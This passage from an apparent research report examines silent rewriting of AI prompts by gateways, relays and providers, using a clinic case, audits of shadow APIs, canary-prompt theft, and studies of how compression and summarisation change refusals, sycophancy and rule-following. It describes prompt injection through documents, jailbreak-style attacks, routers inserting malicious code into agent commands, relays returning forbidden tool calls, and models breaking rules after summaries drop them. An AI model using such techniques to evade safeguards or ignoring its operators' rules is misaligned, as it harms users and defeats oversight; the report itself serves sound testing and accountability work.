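A company can disclose its rewriting by mentioning it in the terms of service, attaching a notice to each affected request, or providing the text the model actually received. People learn very different amounts from these three kinds of disclosure.

From a general notice such as "we may modify prompts to improve performance", the clinic learns that changes happen, but not whether Maria Lopez's message on Tuesday was changed.

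A rewrite is not silent if the middleware gives notice of it on each request. When LiteLLM runs the Compresr feature, it adds a header to the response that names the feature, so the clinic's application can confirm that compression ran. The patient sees nothing unless the clinic passes the notice on. The model gets a fuller notice. By default, LiteLLM appends a marker stating that parts of the content are missing and gives the model a tool to fetch the original, which LiteLLM keeps for up to 15 minutes. The marker is a sensible precaution, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models found deletions more easily when a placeholder showed where the text had been. In the clinic's case, a marker might have led the model to retrieve the clause about kidney disease.

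Access to the effective text is the fullest form of disclosure, and OpenAI gives it to developers for revised image prompts. In an example from OpenAI's *Image generation*, the original request is for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal wears the scarf. In the revised prompt, the otter wears it and the style is "heartwarming". A notice saying only that the prompt had changed would not have revealed either decision.

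A rewrite should count as silent towards anyone who can't learn that this particular request was changed. General notice doesn't tell them that, though whether it shifts any responsibility is a separate question. In a clinic, even notice for each request is rather weak without the rewritten text. "We shortened your message" would reassure most patients, but seeing the shortened message would give Maria Lopez a chance to notice that it left out her kidney disease.

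### Substitution, tampering, copying and injection

Several other things can go wrong on the way to a model and back, and they need different evidence.

In model substitution, the message is unchanged but goes to a different model from the one the customer asked for. The clinic might pay for a frontier model and get a cheap one that is less accurate about ibuprofen. In response tampering, the model receives the right message, but someone alters its answer on the way back, for example by deleting a warning about kidneys. Tampering is more dangerous when software acts on the answer. Xie and colleagues note that one altered shell command can let an attacker run code on a developer's machine. *Rewriting the Response Path*, a 2026 paper on this kind of tampering, proposes that a gateway next to the model sign the fields an agent will act on, so that a relay can't alter them undetected.

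A relay can keep a copy of every patient's message, or search the traffic for passwords, and still deliver each request unchanged. This harms privacy, but comparing the original and effective requests would show no difference.

Prompt injection through documents is closer to rewriting, because the model follows instructions that the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* describes it as a case where the user is trusted but a web page, email or tool result contains hostile instructions. If the patient pastes in a web page with hidden instructions, the request arrives exactly as sent and the page's author is to blame. If the clinic's gateway looks up that page and adds it to the patient's message, that is a rewrite as well as an injection, and both the gateway's operator and the page's author have something to explain.

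### Hard cases

The clinic's confidential system prompt is not a silent rewrite, because the clinic is adding its own instructions in the place meant for them and the patient's message reaches the model unchanged. Keeping such instructions private is common. Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its own chat models, but *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) relies on leaked copies for the parts about tools. Secrecy may be objectionable for other reasons, particularly if the instructions work against the patient. A silent rewrite would occur if the clinic put its own words under the "user" label, or if the vendor edited the clinic's system prompt without telling the clinic.

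If a patient clicks an "improve my message" button, sees the new version and presses send, they have adopted it, and it becomes the original request. If the button rewrites and sends in one step, the patient knows the message changed but not how. The patient also has to be the one who chooses the rewrite. LiteLLM lets the calling program opt in to compression for a single request, but here the calling program belongs to the clinic, so the clinic makes that choice.

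Truncation disclosed only in the documentation is silent towards the patient, who will never read a developer's manual. Whether it is silent towards the clinic is harder to decide. OpenRouter publishes a fairly exact rule for models with short limits, and another for conversations with too many messages, in which it keeps half from the start and half from the end. A developer who knows the rule and counts the tokens can work out that a request was probably cut. Publishing these rules is much better than saying "we may modify prompts", but few developers will do the calculation for each message.

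Safety filters that soften requests have the most sympathetic motive. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes how its version of DALL·E 3, retired in March 2026, revised every prompt, partly to steer it away from public figures, copyrighted characters and violence. Microsoft said the revision maintained the user's intent, which is hard to believe if the user asked for a named politician and the revision removed the name. The system did return the revised prompt, so the change wasn't silent to developers. A good motive may affect how much blame a rewrite deserves, but the text has still been changed. Suppose a parent asks how many tablets would poison a toddler, because the toddler has just swallowed some, and a filter turns this into a question about storing medicines safely. After an outright refusal, the parent would at least know to look elsewhere.

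Providers add text too. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the company's interface adds a system prompt to every request that contains tools, 286 tokens long for Claude Opus 5.5. This changes nothing that the clinic or the patient wrote, and the clinic can know it's there because it applies to every request with tools. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a practice that is harder to classify. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. Customers have general notice of this practice, but the company describes no notice for individual requests. Under the definition used here, each such addition is a silent rewrite, though arguably a justified one, since telling spammers about the instructions would help them evade the safeguard. That justification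 doesn't apply to variant D, where the provider deletes part of a patient's question without telling the patient or the clinic.

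## What outside tests have found in routers and relays

Proving a silent rewrite requires both the original request and the version the model received, and a relay's customers have only the original. They can still test the relay indirectly by comparing its answers and token counts with the provider's own, or by hiding a fake password in a message and watching whether anyone tries it. Several research teams ran tests like these in 2025 and 2026 and found many signs of model substitution and some clear cases of altered answers and copied prompts. Direct proof that a relay changed a request is rare, and most evidence of such changes has another possible explanation.

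Wu and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of paid relays. In October 2026 they bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays and sent the same requests to the relays and to the official services. They repeated nearly all the tests 11 to 18 days later. They found the relays by asking chatbots for recommendations and searching the web and community lists. For most of the sample, they required an English interface, payment by card or PayPal, and a minimum deposit of no more than $15. Because the sample wasn't random, the results don't show how common a problem is among relays in general. The researchers kept the relays anonymous, so customers can't look up the results for their own.

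### Counting tokens

A response normally includes a count of the input tokens the model read. If a relay's count is much higher than the official service's for the same request, someone either added text or changed the count.

For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official service counted 36 input tokens. Two relays reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. All three relays listed 4,224 of those tokens as cached, meaning the provider had recently processed the same text and charged less to process it again.

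A hidden system prompt would produce this pattern, because it would be identical on every request, so its length would stay constant and the provider could cache it. The three relays' figures are so close that the relays may share a supplier or some software further along the path. But a relay controls the usage report that its customers see, and it could inflate the count without adding any text to the prompt. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which had happened.

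The testers' best evidence of added text came from a relay that reported about 59,500 extra tokens on a typical request to Claude Opus 5. Its answers also mentioned disabled tools, as a coding assistant's might. The relay probably adds a coding assistant's instructions to every request. If its operator tells customers this, the added instructions are a feature they have bought rather than a silent rewrite.

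Clues in the answers can mislead. The researchers wrote an instruction not to search the web and sent it to both another relay and the official service. When the relay's copy of Claude Opus 5 mentioned the instruction, it looked like a leaked hidden prompt.

Customers may pay for extra tokens whether or not the extra text exists. Six relays let the researchers check their account balance before and after the second round, and all six charged exactly what their reported usage and listed prices implied. One of the six was also among the five relays that reported more than 4,000 extra tokens. Its bill for GPT-6 Astra was 40 cents, including about 11 cents for cached tokens, and a customer who checked it against the price list would have found nothing wrong.

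Three relays reported between 97 and 355 fewer input tokens than the official service for Claude Opus 5. They may count tokens differently. They may also have dropped part of the request, a possibility the researchers didn't test. The requests included a tool definition, which makes Anthropic's interface add its own system prompt, so a relay that removed the definition would report fewer tokens for both.

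The clinic would need to look for a shortfall in the token count. Maria Lopez's 80-token message became a 50-token request, and a clinic that knew the original length could notice that the request was 30 tokens shorter. If the added system prompt had been 30 tokens longer, the total would have been 80 again, and the clinic could not have detected the change from the count.

### Comparing answers

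Another test is to ask the relay and the official service the same questions and compare how often each is right. The questions have to be ones that the advertised model can answer and a cheaper one can't. Wu and colleagues began with 96 and chose 25 for each model. The official model had answered each of these correctly in at least two of three attempts, while at least two of three cheaper models had each failed at least twice. They then asked every question five times and calculated the gap:

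gap = share of official answers that were correct − share of relay answers that were correct

A relay's version of a model was flagged if the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, or if the gap was at least 20 percentage points and came close to significance.

A link between low prices and worse answers is plausible but unproven. In the first round, the researchers flagged at least one model at 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price, and at 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which misses the usual 5% threshold. In the second round the figures were 6 of 9 and 2 of 10, again with p = 0.07, but this round retested the same relays, so it did not enlarge the sample. A stricter way of counting gave p = 0.02 in the first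 round, but the researchers added it only after the main test had missed the threshold, and they warn against treating it as stronger evidence.

Some individual gaps are too large to dismiss. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, against 100% for the official service, and the gap was almost the same in the second round. Smaller gaps were less consistent. Of the 35 relay-model combinations the researchers tested twice, seven gained or lost a flag in the second round.

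One relay that charged the official price showed no gap for GPT-6 Astra in the first round and a gap of 25 points in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and Super Bowl LX had not happened yet, and at other times answered the same questions correctly. The relay, or a supplier behind it, had most likely begun sending some requests to an older model.

The comparison shows that a customer isn't getting the official service, but it is much worse at showing why. In an early trial, the researchers' prompt told the models to refuse explicitly if they didn't know an answer. Claude Opus 5 got 6 of 40 answers right with that instruction and 20 of 40 after they removed it. The trial wasn't designed to isolate the cause, but it suggests that adding a single sentence could make a frontier model look like a cheaper one. The cause is also unclear for a relay that refused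 29 of 135 harmless requests to Claude Opus 5, when the official service refused one. A different model, an added instruction or a filter could each have caused the extra refusals.

These tests also can't detect variant D, because a change on the provider's own servers would affect both sides of the comparison.

### Relays that divert only some requests

To save money without being caught, a relay's operator could send only a fraction of its traffic to a cheaper model. To see whether their test could detect this, Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from the cheaper models in known proportions and ran 1,000 simulated tests for each mixture. The table gives the percentage of those tests that raised a flag.

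| Model sold | Model substituted | 10% of requests diverted | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1 | 54.2 | 99.5 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
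| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 4.0 | 77.7 | 100 |

The test works well against a weak substitute, but a relay could send a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra requests to GPT-6 Luna and still pass 96% of the time. Luna's knowledge is more recent than Astra's, so questions about recent events don't tell the two models apart. These figures overstate how well the test detects substitution, because the researchers chose the questions using the same substitute answers they later mixed in. The test raised no false alarms when every answer came from the official service.

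An occasional rewrite would be just as hard to catch. A compressor that ran only on long messages, for example, would pass any test that used only short questions.

Wu and colleagues describe two other recent tools. IRIS, by Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), compares a service's answers with profiles of known models and is designed to catch model substitution even when it affects only some requests. GateScope, by Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), measured ten gateways on consistency, billing, speed and memory across several conversation turns. The memory test is the most relevant to the clinic because a gateway that trimmed earlier turns should do badly on it. A weaker model should also do badly, so a poor result would not prove that the gateway had rewritten the prompt.

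### The shadow-API audit

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited what they call shadow APIs. These relays sell access on their own credentials, get around the provider's regional restrictions and don't document where they send requests. The researchers searched the code behind published papers and found 17 such services, which 187 papers had used. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular services, or 24 endpoints in all. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.

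To identify the model behind each endpoint, the researchers used a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the tool was right 96% of the time.

This is good evidence of substitution overall, though some of the matches are hard to believe. The tool matched "GPT-5" at two of the services to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet those endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, solved 3% of the same problems. Either the tool was wrong about these two endpoints, or the services sent only some requests to a small model.

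The result closest to the clinic's case came from a set of medical licensing questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of them correctly through the official service and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. One question was about a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks for a transfer to another hospital. The official service answered it correctly in all three runs, and the shadow APIs got it wrong.

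The fingerprints at all three services nevertheless matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, so customers were probably getting the right model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. That would involve changing a setting in the request, which would be a silent rewrite if customers weren't told. Cutting the prompt short or processing it in some other hidden way could also lower the scores, and the researchers' methods can't distinguish between these causes. The accuracy losses at the three services were within a percentage point of each other, which suggests a common cause.

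The researchers also sent harmful requests disguised with four known jailbreak methods, and used another model to score how harmful the answers were. Some scores were higher through shadow APIs than through the official service, and others were lower. On one set of requests, GPT-5-mini's score rose slightly, from 0.02 through the official service to 0.04 through one shadow API, when the attack encoded the request as a string of letters and digits. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.90 through the official service to about 0.67 through all three shadow APIs under an attack that reverses the characters in a sentence.

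A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a service is safer, because a model with less reasoning may just be worse at reading backwards and so fail to answer harmful and harmless requests alike. The audit does show that a safety result obtained through one of these services may not hold for the official model. Only a controlled experiment, in which the researcher knows exactly what changed, could show whether rewriting was the cause.

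Across the 24 endpoints, price didn't predict how much accuracy a customer lost. Some relays now display badges for passing model verification, and public websites rank relays by their own tests. Wu and colleagues looked at the descriptions of two such sites and found no validation data that would justify treating a good score as a guarantee.

### Tampered answers and forbidden tools

Wu and colleagues tested for response tampering by asking for code and installation instructions, then searching the answers for suspicious additions such as hidden commands, unfamiliar links or software packages with names close to real ones. Automatic screening flagged 91 of the 3,332 relay answers. The researchers read all 91 and confirmed no injections. They put the upper limit on the injection rate at 0.09% of answers. This assumes that the answers were independent, which is doubtful when the same relays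 answer similar questions repeatedly.

They also sent Claude Opus 5 requests that defined a dummy tool and told the model not to call any tools. In the first round, four relays returned calls to the dummy tool anyway, 24 of the 30 from one relay. The official service never did this, and no relay did in the second round.

A relay might have rewritten the request by dropping the ban before forwarding it, much as LiteLLM can delete settings that a model doesn't support. Or the relay might have altered the answer, or the model behind it might have ignored the ban. Whatever the cause, an application that ran such a call would do something it had forbidden. Wu and colleagues recommend that applications check every tool call against their own rules before running it.

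*Your Agent Is Mine*, an April 2026 study by Liu, Shou and colleagues of 28 paid and 400 free routers, found outright attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into the instructions that software agents would run. In one case the changes began only after 50 ordinary requests, and in another they affected only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking anyone. This is direct evidence that routers tampered with responses, but not that they changed requests.

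The two studies are compatible. Nine routers out of 428 is about 2%, and if 2% of all relays tampered with answers, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also used single requests with no real tools or passwords at stake, so their test could have missed a relay that tampers only with valuable targets.

### Marked prompts

A router can copy secrets from a prompt without leaving a trace in the answer, so researchers plant secrets and check whether anyone uses them. Liu and colleagues passed fake cloud credentials through the routers they tested, and 17 of the free routers used them. One router also emptied a cryptocurrency wallet after the researchers exposed the wallet's key.

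Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes a much larger test by the security company Dragos, which sent about two million marked prompts to popular AI services between July and November 2026. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that each prompt contained its own web links and login keys, and that the keys were tied to empty cloud accounts that Dragos monitored. Each link or key appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have seen at least that part of the prompt.

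Attackers had broken into three companies that host models, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests that the company had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the company from storing them.

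Prompts also leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace where individuals resell access to models, some sellers offered the lowest price, recorded the prompts they received and tried the passwords in them. Dragos also found a router forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator later told Dragos it had stopped.

Dragos found such hidden stages by sending slightly faulty requests. Each router along the path wraps the next one's error message in its own, so the final error shows traces of the stages behind it. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify. This matters for accountability even when nobody steals anything, because a clinic could name its gateway and its provider and still not know everyone who had handled a patient's message.

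OpenRouter responded on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It announced that it had removed three providers, withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (some only as a precaution) and notified every customer who might be affected. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and that it was adapting Dragos's method to run similar checks continuously. It has not named the three providers, and nobody has said whether they are the three that attackers broke into.

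Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Dragos's post didn't name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos identified it as MiniMax.

MiniMax published its own explanation on 24 November. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the company said a security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, stored them in its logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that the affected requests included zero-retention ones. MiniMax said it had since deleted the stored links and disabled the system on the routes it had confirmed, and had found no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties.

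That explanation covers the automated visits, but people also opened at least one link. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the company only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies infers that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the whole prompt, but a stored copy of the link would have been enough, and MiniMax says it kept links in its logs. Either way, the episode contradicts the promise of zero retention, but it doesn't show how much of the prompt the company had kept.

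All of this is evidence of copying. A marked prompt can show that someone read it, but not whether it reached the model unchanged.

### Cheap relays and enterprise gateways

None of these tests focused on the kind of gateway that the clinic uses. In their first search, Wu and colleagues found 15 candidates and excluded four because they sold only to enterprises. Zhang and colleagues left out gateways that customers run with their own provider credentials and routers that disclose their routes, such as OpenRouter. Liu and colleagues tested 428 routers, 400 of which were free.

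Operators of cheap relays also have different reasons to misbehave than gateway vendors do. A relay operator can make money by swapping in a cheaper model, and may be impossible to find afterwards. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results. A gateway vendor usually has a registered name, a contract with the clinic and a reputation to protect. If its gateway drops the mention of kidney disease, the more likely cause is a documented feature that someone switched on. The relay figures would probably overstate the risk of fraud in enterprise gateways, and they are of almost no use for estimating the risk of an accident.

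Attackers can exploit reputable products too. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, and Help Net Security reports that it had access to every request and response on the affected systems.

The clinic can test its gateway more thoroughly than a relay's customer can test a relay. If it has its own account with the provider, it can send the same messages directly and through the gateway, and take the token counts from the provider's records. A good test message would mention kidney disease and ask how much ibuprofen is safe, as the patient did. The clinic could then compare how often the two sets of answers warn about kidneys. Asking the model to list the patient's illnesses would be a weaker test, because the compressor would probably leave the kidney disease in.

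## Whether rewriting changes a model's safety behaviour

If the clinic gets fewer kidney warnings through the gateway than directly from the model, something on the path has changed the answers, but it may not be the rewriting. The gateway might also have changed a setting or picked another model. The cause of the safety scores in the shadow-API audit was unclear for the same reason. To test whether the rewriting is responsible, the clinic needs an experiment in which only the text of the request differs.

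### A fair test

The clinic can copy the effective request from the gateway, then send it and the original directly to the provider. Both should go to the same model with the same settings, alternating between them in case the provider updates the model partway through. The effect of the rewrite on kidney warnings is then p′ − p, the share of responses with a kidney warning for the rewritten version minus the share for the original.

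The clinic must send each version many more times to detect a small effect than a large one. If p is 95% and p′ is 5%, ten times would be plenty. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calculated that if a model answers safely 90% of the time, 500 questions per version give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5.8 percentage points.

Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which version of the question produced them. They should judge every answer against the patient's original question, because an answer that suits the rewritten one can still be dangerous for the patient.

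The most convincing test is to restore the deleted words. If restoring the clause about kidney disease brings the warnings back, but restoring the sentence about the mattress does not, then deleting the clause caused the warnings to disappear. This would show the deletion's average effect, but a court would still have to decide whether it caused a particular patient's injury.

Safety behaviour includes refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, warning people about dangers and following the operator's rules. Rewriting a prompt can improve one of these and worsen another, and a single safety score can hide both changes.

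### Splitting a request into parts

Gringras ran the largest experiment of this kind. In the October 2026 version, he analysed 60,112 scored responses from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. He used four benchmarks, which tested for social bias, common misconceptions and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses), and checked whether the model refused the right requests.

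Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work much as a wrapper does. The first let the model work in steps with simple tools, such as a calculator. The second made another call to criticise the first answer. The third, map-reduce, had the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate request, and combine the results.

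Across the four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 68.6% of answers produced with map-reduce, a drop of 7.3 points. The other two scaffolds each lowered the percentage of safe answers by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter.

Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. That figure depends on the mix of benchmarks. On the misconceptions benchmark, the safe share fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, or about one extra unsafe answer for every five questions. On the refusal benchmark, scores improved by 8.4 points, although Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

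Many of the answers counted as unsafe were wrong choices in multiple-choice questions, such as picking a popular myth over the truth. These mistakes are far less serious than giving dangerous instructions, though repeating a medical myth could still harm a patient.

When the model wrote sub-questions for map-reduce, it usually left out the multiple-choice options. In a sample of 150 tasks, 75 of the original requests contained options, but at most five of the sub-questions in any one position (first, second and so on) did. The final step received the full question, but it had to choose among the options using answers written without them.

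Gringras then put the options back into every sub-question and retested five models on 200 of the questions. The table gives the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Split | Split, with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

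Opus 4.6 lost 32 safe answers in the split and regained 29 of them (91%) when the options were restored. GPT-5.2 regained 40% and Llama 4 regained none, so the missing options can't be the whole explanation. The restored version also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

Map-reduce made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of direct answers but only 32.2% of map-reduce answers, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across all five models tested rose by just 0.4 points, so the average alone would not reveal these changes.

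One possible reason is that Opus's sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions about half the time, and Llama's did so about a quarter of the time. Both models resisted less often when this happened. But Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and found it by searching for particular words, so the explanation remains a guess.

### How much of the drop is measurement

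Anyone who runs these benchmarks through map-reduce faces the 7.3-point difference in scores. It doesn't show that the models themselves became less safe by that amount, because the scores also depend on how the researcher asks the questions and marks the answers.

Gringras gave five models the same unsplit questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy questions, the models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open-ended ones, so even this gap reflects both a change in behaviour and a change in how the answers were marked.

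With map-reduce, the scoring program couldn't extract an answer from 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice responses, compared with 0.3% of its direct responses, and it counted these failures as unsafe. Excluding them reduces Opus's drop on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

A poor scoring method can reverse a result. When Gringras identified DeepSeek's refusals by keyword search, one measure of its caution fell by 14.2 points under map-reduce, but the same measure rose by 3.6 points when another model scored the same responses. A vendor that tests its own gateway with a keyword search could easily get a falsely reassuring or alarming result.

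### Adding instructions

Gateways also add instructions. To test this separately, Gringras passed questions through a chain of four calls and changed only how strongly the instructions told the model to look for bias. Mild wording changed accuracy on the bias benchmark by less than 4 points for every model. The strongest wording lowered accuracy for all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22 points (Mistral Large 2).

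Most of the loss came from questions whose answer was plainly in the passage. The models overcorrected for bias and answered "unknown" to 31.6% of these questions, up from 9.4%. By contrast, strong warnings about misconceptions raised every model's score on the misconceptions benchmark, by up to 18.7 points.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from a system prompt that asked models to think about possible harm. With the prompt, GPT-5.2 handled 99% of harmful requests safely, up from 78%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.3% to 13.3%. With the older GPT-4.1, safe handling rose from 20% to 76% and refusals of harmless requests fell slightly. An operator that added such a prompt for every model behind its gateway would therefore get different side effects from each.

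### Summaries that lose the rules

The best evidence that a deletion can cause unsafe behaviour comes from experiments on summarising. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request to break the rule. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all their tools were simulated.

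No model broke the rule when it could see the whole conversation. After a model had summarised the earlier turns, the violation rate rose to 30% on average. It was 19% for Claude, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini and 4% for Gemini. The samples were small, at 27 attempts per model, and Chen deliberately made the summaries very short.

Chen also put the deleted text back. GLM-5.1, an open model, broke the rule 60% of the time when its summary left the rule out, and never when the same summary included it. It also never broke the rule in a long conversation that nobody had shortened, so length wasn't the cause.

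In another test, Chen had one model write the summary and a different one act on it. GLM broke the rule 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke it 93% of the time with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 attempts, but the differences are large. They matter for accountability because a company that chooses a poor summariser can make a model break rules it would otherwise have followed.

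Violations of rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, rose by 6. Training had already taught the models to respect many of the general norms, but a model can only learn a company's spending limit from the conversation.

Summarising caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which Chen's software left intact, but violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user. The clinic's own rules would therefore probably survive a summariser of this kind. A patient who mentioned kidney disease in the first message and asked about ibuprofen in the tenth would have less protection, although a medical fact isn't a rule and summarisers may treat it differently.

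*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines longer tasks with more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one task, the models had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary lost about one of the three rules, and about two were gone by the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

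These figures count missing rules, whether or not the models went on to break them. Operators might not notice a problem, because summarising earlier and more often made little difference to how well Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the tasks. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but not a rule that appeared only in the conversation.

### Deleting words and translating

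Lukauskas (2026), in *Lost in Compression*, tested several compressors like the clinic's in ten languages and on eleven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. One was LLMLingua-2, which Kong's gateway uses. The models had to answer questions about a passage after a compressor had shortened it, and he measured how much of the passage's usefulness was left:

usefulness kept = (accuracy with the shortened passage − accuracy with no passage) ÷ (accuracy with the full passage − accuracy with no passage)

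When LLMLingua-2 was set to keep 75% of an English passage, GPT-5.4-mini retained 88% of its usefulness and Claude Haiku 4.5 retained 95%. At a target of 33%, close to the ratio in Kong's sample settings for longer messages, the figures were 57% and 62%. These losses are hard to reconcile with the "negligible accuracy loss" that vendors and tutorials cite.

Compression did much more damage in other languages. At the 33% target, a shortened Lithuanian passage kept only 10% of its usefulness to GPT-5.4-mini, and a shortened Chinese passage was slightly worse than none. The likely cause is that LLMLingua-2 learned from English examples what to delete. XProvence, a compressor trained on many languages, showed no such gap with GPT-5.4-mini. A clinic that tested its compressor only in English could badly underestimate the risk to patients who use other languages.

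Claude Haiku declined to answer 25.7% of the time when given Chinese passages that XProvence had pruned heavily. XProvence almost always kept or deleted a Chinese passage whole, so the model was probably being asked about an empty passage. Declining is sensible in that case and far safer than guessing, but an operator who saw only the refusal rate might blame the model for being overcautious.

Lukauskas also tried translating passages into English before compressing them. In three of the five languages he tested, this worked at least as well as compressing the original and used about half as many tokens. He measured how accurately the models answered reading questions, not whether they refused harmful requests or warned people about dangers. Good accuracy probably helps with warnings, since a model has to get the facts right before it can identify a risk, but that is an inference from his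 results.

### Compressing requests into vectors

The largest falls in refusals come from a different kind of compression, in which an encoder turns each request into vectors, lists of numbers that the model reads in place of words. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tested 156 harmful requests with and without this compression. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 150 of them (96.15%) as ordinary text and 57 (36.54%) after compression. LLaMA-2-7B refused 152 (97.44%) as ordinary text and 134 (85.9%) after compression.

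Nguyen and Lin's explanation starts with the encoders' training, which rewards keeping the information needed to reconstruct the original text but not preserving whatever makes a model refuse. Earlier research had linked refusals to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. Nguyen and Lin measured that direction in two models and found that harmful requests moved the activity towards refusal when given as ordinary text, but away from it after compression. Adding a correction to the vectors brought refusals back to near their original level, which suggests that the models could still refuse but no longer received the signal to do so.

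The explanation fits Mistral-7B better than LLaMA-2-7B. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 62.82% to 10.9%, as expected. LLaMA-2-7B still refused 85.9% of the compressed requests, even though its activity had also moved away from refusal, so something else must also be making it refuse. The researchers didn't include LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose refusal rate fell the most, in this analysis.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to the effect of a gateway in front of a frontier model, because the researchers tested small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and converted the whole request into vectors. Existing systems of this kind usually compress a long document and leave the user's question as text. Gateways send text to hosted models and cannot insert their own vectors. Variant D is the closest match in the clinic case, since a provider that runs the model could in principle compress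 requests this way.

### Who seems to be asking

A rewriter can keep every fact and still change who appears to be asking. The summary of Maria Lopez's message in an earlier section ("Physiotherapist advised stretching; has bought a firmer mattress") reads more like a doctor's notes than a patient's question.

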